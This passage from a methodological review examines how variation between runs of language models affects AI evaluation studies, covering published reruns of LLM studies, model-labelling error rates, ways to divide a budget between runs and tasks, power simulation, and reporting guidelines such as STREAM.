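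Paskov and colleagues explain that the consequences of a model update during a trial depend on who is affected. If the update reaches some participants before others, people in the same arm use different systems at the same time, which threatens internal validity. If it reaches everyone at once, the comparison between arms can remain valid, but the trial estimates the effect of a changing system over that period. Longer trials are more likely to include an update. In the Active Site trial, participants received GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The researchers planned these additions and could date them, but an unannounced update may go unnoticed.

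The treatment can also differ because participants choose their own tools. In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?*, Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues (2026) studied 18 students who wrote unit tests, short programs that check whether other code works. One group was supposed to use TestCompass, an AI tutor that suggests what to test but doesn't write the tests. The other was going to use ChatGPT, but the university's ethics board restricted the study, and the students could use Claude, Gemini or GitHub Copilot Chat instead.

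As in the example of the three surgeons, that group's average applies only to the mix of assistants these students chose. Comparing the assistants wouldn't help, because the group had only ten students and more experienced students may have preferred certain tools. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition was not fully standardized, and they describe the study as a comparison of two forms of AI support.

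The researchers randomly assigned nine students to each group, but one student in the TestCompass group used only a general assistant. They moved that student to the other group for the analysis, which left eight students in the TestCompass group and ten in the other. If the student abandoned TestCompass because the task was going badly, the move would have made TestCompass look better than it was.

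Fang and colleagues conclude that most measures of test quality were comparable, but their trial was too small to establish this. With groups of eight and ten students, it had 80 percent power only for differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. On the second task, the TestCompass group's tests caught 80.8 percent of deliberately introduced faults, compared with 91.5 percent for the group using general assistants, a difference that was not significant. The students with general assistants did write significantly more tests on that task, an average of 27.6 compared with 17.9.

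### Separating differences between runs from differences between users

In most of these trials, nobody can tell how much of the variation came from the model's runs and how much from the people. In the sales study, a variance of 164 among the marks in the chatbot arm could be 100 from differences between people and 64 from differences between runs, or 144 and 20. Recruiting more analysts would give a better estimate of the total variance but wouldn't show how much came from each source.

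Subtracting the unaided arm's variance of 100 would give the run variance only if the chatbot didn't change how much analysts differ from one another. The estimate would also be very imprecise in a small trial. With ten people in each arm, the 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two variances would be about 0.4 to 6.6, which is too wide to tell which arm varied more.

People remember tasks they have done, so asking them to repeat one doesn't work well, and giving them a new one adds differences between tasks. The developers in METR's trial each completed about 15 tasks, but the variation in one developer's times still reflects task difficulty and concentration as well as the quality of the model's replies.

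In one experiment in their trial, Bean and colleagues came closer to holding the user constant by replacing the participants with copies of GPT-4o instructed to act as patients with no medical knowledge. They ran ten conversations for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. In 26 of the 30, the simulated patients chose the right option in all ten conversations or in none. The published figures imply that run variance made up at most about 15 percent of the total variance in these choices.

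The simulated patients' results varied less than those of real participants, which suggests that much of the variation in the trial came from what people typed and how they used the replies. But the simulated patients were poor substitutes for people, because their accuracy on a scenario only weakly predicted how often real participants chose the right option, and didn't predict how often participants succeeded in naming conditions.

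They may also have made the models look more consistent than they are for real users. A patient who describes every symptom clearly may get the same advice in every run, while a vague message could leave two answers about equally likely. If so, run variance depends on the user as well as the model, and teaching people to describe their symptoms better could reduce both sources of variation.

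## Reruns and reviews of published studies

Other researchers can sometimes check whether a published result depended on lucky outputs. They can reanalyse the stored data, regenerate the AI outputs from the same prompts, or repeat the whole study with new people.

### Three kinds of check

| Check | What changes | What it can show about run variance |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | At most the analysis code | Nothing, unless the original researchers saved several runs of each prompt |
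| Regeneration | The outputs, and often the model | How much runs differ, if there are enough new ones |
| Repetition with new people | The people, the outputs and often the model | Only its combined effect with everything else that changed |

A second team reanalyzing the hypothetical sales study would average the same ten marks for the chatbot group and get 72 again. The team might find a mistyped mark or an analyst the researchers had dropped. But it couldn't tell whether the chatbot's replies happened to be unusually good, because every forecast would still be based on the replies from that one afternoon.

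Regenerating the outputs is the only check that can vary the runs without changing anything else, but it takes many new runs. If marks vary between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 11. It would therefore be unremarkable for a forecast to score 72 in the paper and 62 in one rerun.

*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) warns that the distribution of outputs may shift over time even when the model version and prompt stay the same, so a gap between the new runs' average and the published figure is not necessarily due to chance.

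Repeating a study with new people can't isolate run variance. If someone repeated the sales trial exactly, with ten new analysts in each group, the difference between the original and new estimates would have a standard deviation of 7.3 points. That figure would still be 6.3 if every chatbot run were equally good, so a failed repetition would be very weak evidence that the original result depended on lucky runs.

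### The reanalysis of a creativity study

In *An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity*, Lee and Chung (2024) asked people to think of gifts for a teenager, toys, and new uses for household items. Some participants used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), while others searched the web or worked unaided. Each submitted one idea, and outside evaluators rated it. Ideas from the ChatGPT users scored higher on average.

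Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reran the original code on the original data and got the same main results, with effects of 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations. They found two minor coding errors and a typing error in a table, none of which affected the conclusions. They also wrote new code for the main analysis of two experiments and got matching results. They needed the original code to do this because the original paper left out some of the data cleaning and some reasons for excluding participants.

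This is good evidence that the published numbers follow from the data, but nobody sent the prompts again, so it doesn't show what GPT-3.5 would have suggested on another day. Variation between runs probably doesn't seriously threaten this study, though, because participants held their own sessions.

Prochazka and colleagues also checked how much the participants themselves contributed. In one experiment, participants in the ChatGPT condition who spent longer on their response did not submit ideas that were significantly more creative (r = −0.079, p = 0.449). The researchers take this as a sign that human effort added nothing to ChatGPT's contribution. That is a strong conclusion to draw from time spent, which is a rough measure of effort. The two figures also imply about 94 participants, which gives a 95 percent interval for the correlation of roughly −0.28 to 0.13. If participants did mostly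 submit ChatGPT's ideas unchanged, much of the variation in that group came from differences between the model's runs.

Stored data can also show how similar the outputs were. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* re-examines the same experiments. In one, participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, and 94 percent of the ideas from ChatGPT users "shared overlapping concepts", according to a news report, Axios' *Study* (2025). New runs of GPT-3.5 would probably have produced similar ideas. A different model might have favoured another concept and shifted the group's average.

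### An attempt to rerun 69 studies

The most direct evidence comes from software engineering. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 papers from two leading 2024 conferences. They considered for reruns only the 69 studies that used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of these seemed at first to come with complete code and data, but they could run only five.

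Angermeir and colleagues repeated each of the five studies up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study, and did not ask the original researchers for help. They then checked whether each published figure fell within the range that held about 95 percent of the new results. No study passed on every figure. Two passed on most, and the team judged the other three not reproducible. The table gives examples from all five.

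| Task and measure | Published | Median rerun | 95 percent range of reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating programs from Python, percent correct | 79.9 | 51.9 | 45.6 to 55.3 |
| Translating programs from Go, percent correct | 85.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 to 54.5 |
| Summarising Java code, score | 16.96 | 19.24 | 18.95 to 19.63 |
| Summarising PHP code, score | 19.99 | 16.82 | 16.62 to 17.01 |
| Writing search patterns, percent equivalent to the reference | 11.8 | 8.2 | 7.5 to 9.2 |
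| Finding security flaws, precision in percent | 75.2 | 70.4 | 53.1 to 81.5 |
| Finding security flaws, accuracy in percent | 51.8 | 52.3 | 50.3 to 53.8 |
| Parsing log files, accuracy from 0 to 1 | 0.968 | 0.990 | 0.971 to 0.990 |

Run variance can't plausibly explain the largest failures. The published figure for translating Python is 28 points above the median rerun, while the reruns had a standard deviation of only about 2.5 points. For Go, the gap is 34 points and the standard deviation about 1. The second team had to choose a release of GPT-4, because the original paper did not specify one, and rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. Either could have contributed to the gaps, but the results don't show which did.

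Rerunning the study of code summaries changed a conclusion as well as the scores. The original researchers had proposed a way of adding information to the prompt. In the reruns, this method still slightly beat the ordinary prompt for Java but did worse for Python and PHP. Angermeir and colleagues suspect that their reruns used a newer version of GPT-3.5, which needed different prompting. Most of the original study used a model that OpenAI had already withdrawn, so nobody could rerun that part. The study of search patterns did little better. Only 5 of its 26 published figures fell inside the range, although the main trends reappeared.

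Run variance shows up most clearly in the security study, which passed. For one prompt, precision (the share of the model's warnings that were correct) ranged from 50 to 82 percent over 30 runs. The published 75.2 percent falls within that range, but so would many other figures. Someone who compared two prompts on one run each could see a ten-point difference in precision by chance alone. The log-parsing results varied so little that a published figure of 0.968 failed because the range started at 0.971. The test therefore favours noisy results, and a study it counts as reproducible may not be reliable. Angermeir and colleagues advise caution about the security study for this reason.

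### Why most studies never ran

Most of the 69 studies failed before differences between runs could have any effect. Of all 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to recover the experiment. Eight described the model only in terms such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM", and just 29 reported the temperature.

The 18 studies that had looked complete had more ordinary problems. Six lacked files, six had problems with the versions of other software they needed, and five contained coding errors. Some had several of these problems. Five depended on withdrawn models, which only the provider can restore. This was the only problem specific to commercial LLMs.

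The sample is limited to one provider and two conferences, and it includes papers from one of those conferences only if they carried a badge for sharing their materials. All five rerun studies also measured models working alone, so their results are not direct evidence about people who use AI.

Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, inspected 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 for seven kinds of problem that make studies hard to reproduce. They found none of these problems in 85 papers, or 13.3 percent. The most common problem, at 35.9 percent, was restricted access or unclear legal terms. Missing or incomplete code affected 35.5 percent, and missing version information affected 32.2 percent.

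That last category includes reliance on a proprietary API, so a well-documented study of a commercial model could still count as having a problem. The review was probably too lenient in another way, because the researchers inspected the materials without rerunning the experiments. Angermeir and colleagues found that 13 of the 18 packages that had looked usable to them were not.

Conferences award badges to papers whose materials are available or have passed a review, but these badges are also a poor guide to whether a study can be reproduced. Siddiq and colleagues found that 17 of the 34 papers from 2025 with a badge were missing version information. Readers of those 17 may be able to run the code without knowing which model or software produced the results.

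### What researchers report about their own use of LLMs

Researchers also use LLMs as assistants, for example to sort bug reports or screen papers for a literature review. In these studies the model's output becomes part of the evidence. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (Gomes, Palomba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 software-engineering studies that used LLMs for 69 research tasks and recorded, for each task, whether the study mentioned any threat to validity from the model.

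| Role of the model | Tasks | Tasks with a reported threat |
|---|---|---|
| Did most of the task itself | 42 | 22 (52.4%) |
| Assisted a person who remained responsible | 13 | 3 (23.1%) |
| Judged or scored something | 13 | 5 (38.5%) |
| Advised on a decision | 1 | 0 |
| All roles | 69 | 30 (43.5%) |

Gomes and colleagues suggest that researchers may worry less about the model when a person oversees it. This is plausible, but the numbers are small. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.11 for the difference between 22 of 42 and 3 of 13, even if every task is treated as independent. If the explanation is right, oversight protects less than those researchers suppose, because a model's summary can affect what a person notices even when that person makes the final decision.

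The papers described 33 threats. Ten concerned wrong labels or categories, three concerned dependence on the wording of the prompt, and two concerned dependence on a particular model. Only two came under "workflow instability", the category closest to run variance, and that category also covers automated loops that accumulate errors or never settle on an answer. The description of one threat coded as a labelling error also includes "unpredictable results", so two is not an exact count of the papers that mentioned the problem.

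A paper that doesn't mention a threat may still have dealt with it. Gomes and colleagues say explicitly that such an omission doesn't show that the threat was absent. It also doesn't show that the results were wrong. If a researcher checked every label by hand, run variance may have had no effect on the final data. In an own-session trial, there may be little to report. The review measures only what readers can find out, which for most of these tasks doesn't include whether anyone considered the model's errors.

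### When model labels replace human labels

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's labels change a study's conclusion. "Hacking" here means reaching a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not, because of the researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings.

The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts with 199 prompts in all, producing 13 million labels. The researchers tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted the model's conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human-label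 result in statistical significance or direction.

Their overall error rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels:

error rate = (false positives + missed differences + reversed differences) / 2

The false-positive rate covers hypotheses without a difference in the human labels, and the other two cover hypotheses with one.

| Source of labels | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall error rate |
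|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31 percent of cases. The smallest did so in about half, which is hardly better than random labels. All 18 models are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may do better, since larger models generally made fewer errors.

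Some of these errors occur because changing a few labels can move a p-value across the significance threshold. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the model labels made the result significant almost 70 percent of the time. Even an analysis that used only 1,000 of the human labels reached a different conclusion from the full set about 20 percent of the time. But errors were also common when p-values were far from the threshold.

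A dishonest researcher could often get a false result by choosing which model and prompt to use. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68.3 percent of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. With only the seven best models, a false positive was still possible for 69.7 percent of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels.

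### Separating reruns from other choices

None of these error rates measures how much results vary between runs. Baumann and colleagues set the temperature to 0, and their main analysis compares models and prompts, not repeated runs. A model that returned the same labels on every run could still produce the same 31 percent error rate if those labels differed from the human ones.

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) measured variation between runs separately from variation between task designs. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using 12 task designs and three runs of each at temperature 1. The designs differed in whether the model assigned both labels at once, whether it was given one tweet or six, and whether it had to state its confidence. Median agreement was 0.91 between runs, where 1 is perfect, but 0.76 between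 designs.

The researchers then estimated the share of tweets that were offensive or hateful. The table gives the half-width of a 95 percent interval for that share, in percentage points, as they added each source of uncertainty.

| Sources included | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tweets | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Also reruns | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Also task design | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| Also choice of model | 12.8 | 17.7 |

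Reruns added almost no variation, partly because chance differences between labels average out over 3,000 tweets. With only 30 tweets, the standard deviation from reruns would rise from about 0.4 to 3.6 points if the labels varied independently. For offensive language, the standard deviation from task design was 5.6 points, and a design that makes a model stricter does so however many tweets it labels. In a small study, reruns could therefore matter nearly as much as design.

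Economists have found both reassuring and worrying cases. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) collected three forecasts from a model for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 4 percent of the variance came from differences between calls on the same response, and the rest came from differences between responses. The study averaged the three calls, which would cut the share from reruns to about 1.4 percent. Kim, in an abstract on financial research, reports that measures based on a single run can produce unstable coefficients and spurious significance. This shows that reruns can change a conclusion, but not how often they do.

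The risk is probably greater when the model chooses the analysis as well as supplying the data. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), researchers had LLMs write and run the code for a data analysis ten times per set-up. The models differed in how they handled missing values and which records they included. The estimated slopes fell into distinct clusters and varied in size and sign. Most set-ups still showed no significant relationship, so a reader interested only in significance would usually have reached the same conclusion.

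### The missing rate of false findings

These reviews are strong evidence that reporting is poor and that outsiders cannot check many results. They don't show the rate of false findings caused by run variance. The three failures among the five studies that Angermeir and colleagues reran are a poor basis for estimating this rate, because a 95 percent interval for the failure rate runs from about 15 to 95 percent and the largest discrepancies were far too big to come from run variance.

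To estimate how often regenerating a model's outputs changes a study's conclusion, researchers would need to take a representative sample of published comparisons, regenerate each study's outputs many times with the exact model version it used, and repeat the analysis on every new set. This is feasible for model-only and shared-output studies if the prompts and model are still available. It is much harder for trials in which people held their own conversations with the model.

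## Study designs and reporting that reduce the problem

Researchers often can't regenerate the outputs of a finished study, so it is better to plan for variation between runs before collecting data. The remedies reduce different errors, and some also change what the result applies to.

| Remedy | Error it reduces | Main cost | What the result then applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| More runs per task | Run variance | Computing and marking | The same tasks, averaged over runs |
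| More tasks | Task and run variance | Writing tasks and collecting human work on them | That kind of task |
| More participants with their own sessions | Person and run variance | Recruitment and pay | People given access to the chatbot |
| A pinned version | Drift in the model | Little, until the provider retires it | That version |
| A local deterministic model | Differences between reruns | Speed, and perhaps a weaker model | One output per prompt |
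| One stored output for everyone | Differences between the outputs people see | Almost nothing | That output |
| Many stored outputs, assigned at random | Run variance | Generating and checking the outputs | Typical outputs from that prompt |

### How many runs per task

A researcher with a model-only arm has to divide a budget between tasks and runs. If preparing a task costs cₜ and each run costs cᵣ, then n tasks with k runs each cost n(cₜ + kcᵣ). For a fixed budget, the variance of the average score is proportional to

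(σt² + σr²/k) × (cₜ + kcᵣ)

where σt² is the task variance and σr² the run variance. Multiplying this out gives two terms that depend on k. One, kσt²cᵣ, grows with k because money spent on runs can't buy tasks. The other, σr²cₜ/k, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

k = √[(cost per task ÷ cost per run) × (run variance ÷ task variance)]

Suppose a task costs $50 to prepare, a run costs $1, the task variance is 100 and the run variance is 64. Then k = √(50 × 0.64) = 5.7, or about six runs per task. The table shows what $2,800 would buy.

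| Runs per task | Tasks | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 1.74 points |
| 3 | 52 | 1.53 points |
| 6 | 50 | 1.49 points |
| 12 | 45 | 1.53 points |
| 30 | 35 | 1.71 points |
| 100 | 18 | 2.36 points |

Near the optimum, small changes in the number of runs per task barely affect the standard error, so a rough estimate of the variances is enough to choose that number. With six runs per task, run variance accounts for only about a tenth of the variance of the estimate. Unlimited extra runs would cut the standard error by 5 percent, while doubling the number of tasks would cut it by 29 percent.

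The cost of a run has to include the cost of marking its output. If an expert charges $25 to mark each output, the cost ratio falls from 50 to about 2 and the rule gives one run per task. Repeated runs are therefore good value for code that software can test, but not for forecasts that someone has to read.

If people do the same tasks as the model, the relevant task variance is the variance across tasks of the difference between the model's score and theirs. This is often smaller than the variance of the model's own scores, because tasks that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people too. With a variance of 25 instead of 100, the rule gives about 11 runs.

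Some researchers care only about a fixed set of tasks, such as a standard benchmark. More tasks are then no use to them, and the number of runs depends only on the difference they want to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues use the formula

n = 2 × [(z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ]²

where n is the number of runs per agent, σ is the standard deviation of the total score between runs, and Δ is the true difference. For a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. This is the source of their nine runs to detect a two-point difference when σ is 1.5 points. At a significance level of 0.005, the same formula gives 15.

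For large differences, it gives very small numbers of runs, such as two per agent to detect a five-point difference. These numbers are enough only if the researcher already knows σ. A t-test that estimates σ from those two runs per agent would have about 45 percent power instead of 80 percent.

Repeating a long benchmark takes a lot of compute. The two models that Bjarnason and colleagues ran on their own hardware took about 3,500 GPU-hours for 80 passes through the benchmark, or about 44 per pass. At that rate, nine passes for each of two agents would take almost 800 GPU-hours.

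### Mixed models

Many studies have several people, tasks and outputs at once, and a mixed model can account for all of them in one analysis. For the sales study, it might be

mark = μ + βx + p + t + o + e

where x is 1 for forecasts made with the chatbot and 0 for the others, so β is the chatbot's average effect. The terms p, t and o are random effects for the person, the task and the output. The model treats each of them as a draw from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. Whatever is left over, such as a rater's mood, goes into e. If the chatbot helps some people or tasks more than others, β should also be allowed to vary between them, or the standard error will usually be too small.

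The study design determines which of these terms the analysis can separate. If each output receives only one mark, o and e cannot be separated, so a lucky output looks the same as a generous rater. Separating them requires two or more raters to mark the same output. Separating the person from the output requires several outputs from the same person.

Even with the right design, a variance estimated from a few units is very imprecise. If a researcher could measure the quality of each output perfectly, the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation between outputs would still run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five outputs, and from 0.8 to 1.3 times with 30.

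Real marks also contain error, which can make the estimated variance between outputs zero. This happens 28 percent of the time if nine experts mark three chatbot forecasts, three experts to each, with the variances used earlier (100 between raters and 64 between outputs). The analysis then treats all nine marks as independent, which is the pseudoreplication the researcher was trying to avoid.

With so few outputs, it is safer to average the marks for each output and run an ordinary t-test on the averages. The test will have little power because three outputs provide little evidence. The researcher can also repeat the analysis with several plausible values for the run variance, taken from a pilot or an earlier study, and report whether the conclusion changes.

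### Power analysis by simulation

Standard power formulas don't cover a study in which, say, each rater marks four outputs drawn from three tasks. A researcher can simulate the study instead:

1. Run a pilot in which the model repeats some tasks, and estimate the run variance.
2. Choose the smallest effect worth detecting and plausible variances for people, tasks and raters.
3. Generate a few thousand artificial datasets with the planned design, drawing a new value for every person, task and output.
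4. Analyse each dataset exactly as planned. The share that gives a significant result is the power.
5. Repeat the simulation with no true effect. About 5 percent of the results should be significant.

The last step is easy to skip, but it detects pseudoreplication. With ten raters and one shared output, it would return 34 percent instead of 5 percent.

Suppose 40 raters per arm each mark one forecast, and the chatbot's true advantage is six points. With the same variances, and ignoring chance variation in the human forecasts, a formula gives a power of 11 percent if all 40 raters in the chatbot arm see the same forecast. The power is 30 percent with five chatbot forecasts, 43 percent with ten, and 65 percent if every rater sees a different one. Extra outputs cost almost nothing to generate, so studies of the chatbot's typical quality rarely have a good reason to show everyone the same one.

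A pilot gives an uncertain estimate of run variance. With ten tasks and three runs of each, the estimated standard deviation might be 8 points, with a 95 percent interval from 6.1 to 11.6. The power with ten forecasts would be 53 percent at the low end of that interval and 29 percent at the high end, so it is sensible to plan for the higher standard deviation.

In an own-session trial whose pilot measures people's finished work, a separate run-variance term would count the same variation twice.

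### Pinned versions, logs and replay

Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, require researchers to report the exact model or tool version, the configured settings and the date of the study. They also recommend reporting default settings, because defaults can change. Pinning the model version reduces the risk that the model will change during a study, but does not affect variation between runs. For a model run locally, researchers can also publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the model file, so that others can confirm they have the same file. A provider's system fingerprint is less useful because researchers can use it to detect a change but not to return to the earlier system.

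Baltes and colleagues distinguish interaction logs, which contain the prompts and replies, from runtime traces, which record what an agent did in between, including the input and output of each tool call. They compare publishing these logs to publishing interview transcripts, since a chatbot, like an interviewee, may answer the same question differently two months later. Commercial agents often hide their tool calls, in which case researchers should state what they could not observe.

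With complete logs, researchers can measure run variance after a trial by applying the replay test from the headache example to every participant's first message. The replays need the original system prompt and attached files, and should use the original date wherever the researcher controls it. They should start soon after the trial, before the provider retires the model.

Replay can also show whether the participants were lucky. An expert could grade each of the ten analysts' original first replies alongside 20 replays of the same message, without knowing which reply was the original. With ordinary luck, the originals' average rank should be near the 50th percentile, give or take about 9 percentile points. An average at the 75th percentile would be strong evidence that the chatbot group had unusually good replies.

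The expert would have to mark 210 replies, which could cost more than the original trial. The check also covers only first replies, and if the analyst rewrote a lucky first reply, that reply may have had little effect on the finished forecast.

### Repeatable studies that test one draw

Running a local model in deterministic mode lets another team regenerate every output exactly, but it doesn't make those outputs typical. In a trial where participants run their own sessions, they would still get different replies because they type different prompts. In a study where all participants see the same output, every later team would get the same forecast, even if it was unusually good or bad.

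Giving every participant the same stored output removes differences between outputs, which is useful when the question is about people rather than the chatbot. For example, to test whether a warning label helps analysts notice a mistake, researchers could give all of them the same forecast containing an arithmetic error and show the label to only some of them. Any difference between the two groups then can't come from one group having received better forecasts. The result might not hold for other mistakes, so using several different forecasts would still be better.

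To make a study exactly reproducible while still capturing how much a chatbot's forecasts vary, researchers can generate 40 forecasts in advance, publish all of them, and assign them to raters at random. With a local model that supports seeded sampling in deterministic mode, they can publish the 40 seeds instead. The forecasts must be the first 40 the model produces, because discarding weak ones would make the chatbot look better than it is.

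### What published guidelines require

Three recent sets of guidelines cover parts of this problem.

| Guidance | Requirement on repeated runs | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | None | Run variance, and any way of measuring it |
| STREAM | State the number of runs, for full credit | A minimum number, and any advice on repeated runs in trials with people |
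| Baltes and colleagues | Experiments "should" be repeated, with a justified number of runs | A rule for dividing a budget between runs and tasks |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, contains 33 guidelines for trials with participants. They cover chat logs, shared prompts and checks on whether people used the AI they were assigned. The main text mentions pinning the model version, but this is not one of the 33 guidelines. None of the guidelines covers repeated runs, which is defensible for trials where each participant has their own session with the AI but is a gap for trials that use stored outputs.

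The same document sets a threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, instead of the usual 0.05, on the grounds that early false positives could set bad precedents. It also advises planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations if there is no better evidence. A study that follows both recommendations needs about 170 to 300 people per arm for 80 percent power. Half of the uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues asked experts about had 110 participants or fewer in total.

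A stricter threshold doesn't correct a wrong standard error. With one shared output, a nominal false-positive rate of 0.5 percent is actually 17 percent with ten raters per arm and 63 percent with 100. In small trials, the stricter threshold also makes significant estimates more exaggerated. In the ten-person sales trial, an estimate would have to reach 14.4 points to be significant, up from 10.1, even if the true effect were three points. The guidelines partly guard against this by requiring effect sizes and confidence intervals, and by replacing the label "significant" with grades of evidence.

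*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for how AI developers report tests of their models' chemical and biological capabilities. It requires at least a confidence interval or similar measure for each model's score, and a report earns full credit on this point only if it also gives the number of runs. Because the standard covers reporting rather than the quality of the test, a developer can earn that credit with a single run and an honestly reported interval.

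McCaslin and colleagues also recommend reporting the highest score where it is informative, because one dangerous answer may matter more than the average. It is then essential to report the number of runs as well, since the maximum tends to rise with more runs. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, the highest of ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 about 2.5.

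Their advice on uplift studies is in an appendix, outside the scored criteria. They acknowledge that small studies can be valuable and that cost may force researchers to keep a study small. In that case, they advise researchers to make clear what the study has the power to show and to avoid overstating their conclusions.

Baltes and colleagues come closest to dealing with run variance directly. They recommend repeating experiments, reporting the spread of results, and choosing the number of runs through a power analysis, a pilot, or a check that the statistics have stopped changing. The last option is risky if the researcher watches the difference between two arms and stops when it looks convincing. It is safer to decide in advance how narrow each arm's interval has to be.

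In the guidelines by Baltes and colleagues, "must" mostly covers disclosure and "should" covers methods, so a study can skip repeated runs if it briefly justifies the decision. This is reasonable for expensive agents but may be too lenient for short tasks that cost pennies. Baltes and colleagues cite a survey of 572 code benchmarks, 64 percent of which relied on a single pass without controlling for randomness. The guideline on repetition applies to studies that automatically evaluate a model's performance, not to trials in which participants hold their own conversations.

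### Whether to remove the variation at all

Some researchers would object to removing variation from a study, because variation is part of how people use AI. Bjarnason and colleagues call randomness "a fundamental component of agent performance" and point out that an agent can benefit from it by trying again. A study that removes the variation may therefore measure a product different from the one people use.

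The objection is right about trials in which participants each run their own session with the model, but it doesn't justify testing a single output, because that excludes variation as completely as using a deterministic model would. If variation is part of the treatment, researchers should sample multiple outputs and report how much they vary.

The spread of scores can matter as much as the average. Suppose a client rejects any forecast that scores below 60. If a chatbot group's scores average 72, about 17 percent of its forecasts will fail when the standard deviation is 12.8 points, and about 12 percent when it is 10. A manager choosing between two chatbots would want to know this, but comparing the averages would show no difference.

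### When a team can't afford more participants

A team with only 20 analysts can get a more precise estimate by having each analyst make one forecast with the chatbot and another without it, for different companies and in random order. Suppose 64 of the 100 points of variance between analysts come from lasting differences in skill, and the other 36 change from one forecast to the next. Comparing each analyst's two forecasts removes the lasting differences and reduces the standard error from 5.14 to 2.61 points. Separate groups would need about 39 analysts per arm to reach the same precision.

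Run variance then makes up nearly half of the remaining error, so having each analyst make several forecasts in each condition would help. The design fails if analysts learn something from the chatbot that improves their later unaided work. The gain is also smaller if the chatbot helps some analysts much more than others.

If the team has already run the trial with separate groups, it can report an estimate but not a firm conclusion. *Principles and Guidelines* includes a template for stating the people, task, treatment, comparison and period. For the sales study, the team might report that giving ten analysts the chatbot for one afternoon raised their marks by an estimated six points compared with ten analysts without it (95 percent interval −5 to 17). This result is evidence against a gain of 25 points, but not evidence that the chatbot helps or that it makes no difference.

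The team can make stronger claims about the model alone, because extra runs cost little. It could send the analysts' prompts hundreds of times and report how often the replies contain an arithmetic error that software can detect. The result would be precise for those prompts and that version of the model, but it wouldn't show how many errors the analysts would catch.

Small trials are also more useful if others can combine them. If five teams ran the same trial with ten people per arm and published their means, standard deviations and group sizes, the pooled estimate would have a standard error of 2.3 points. This works only if all five publish whatever they find, because pooling only the significant results would still exaggerate the effect.
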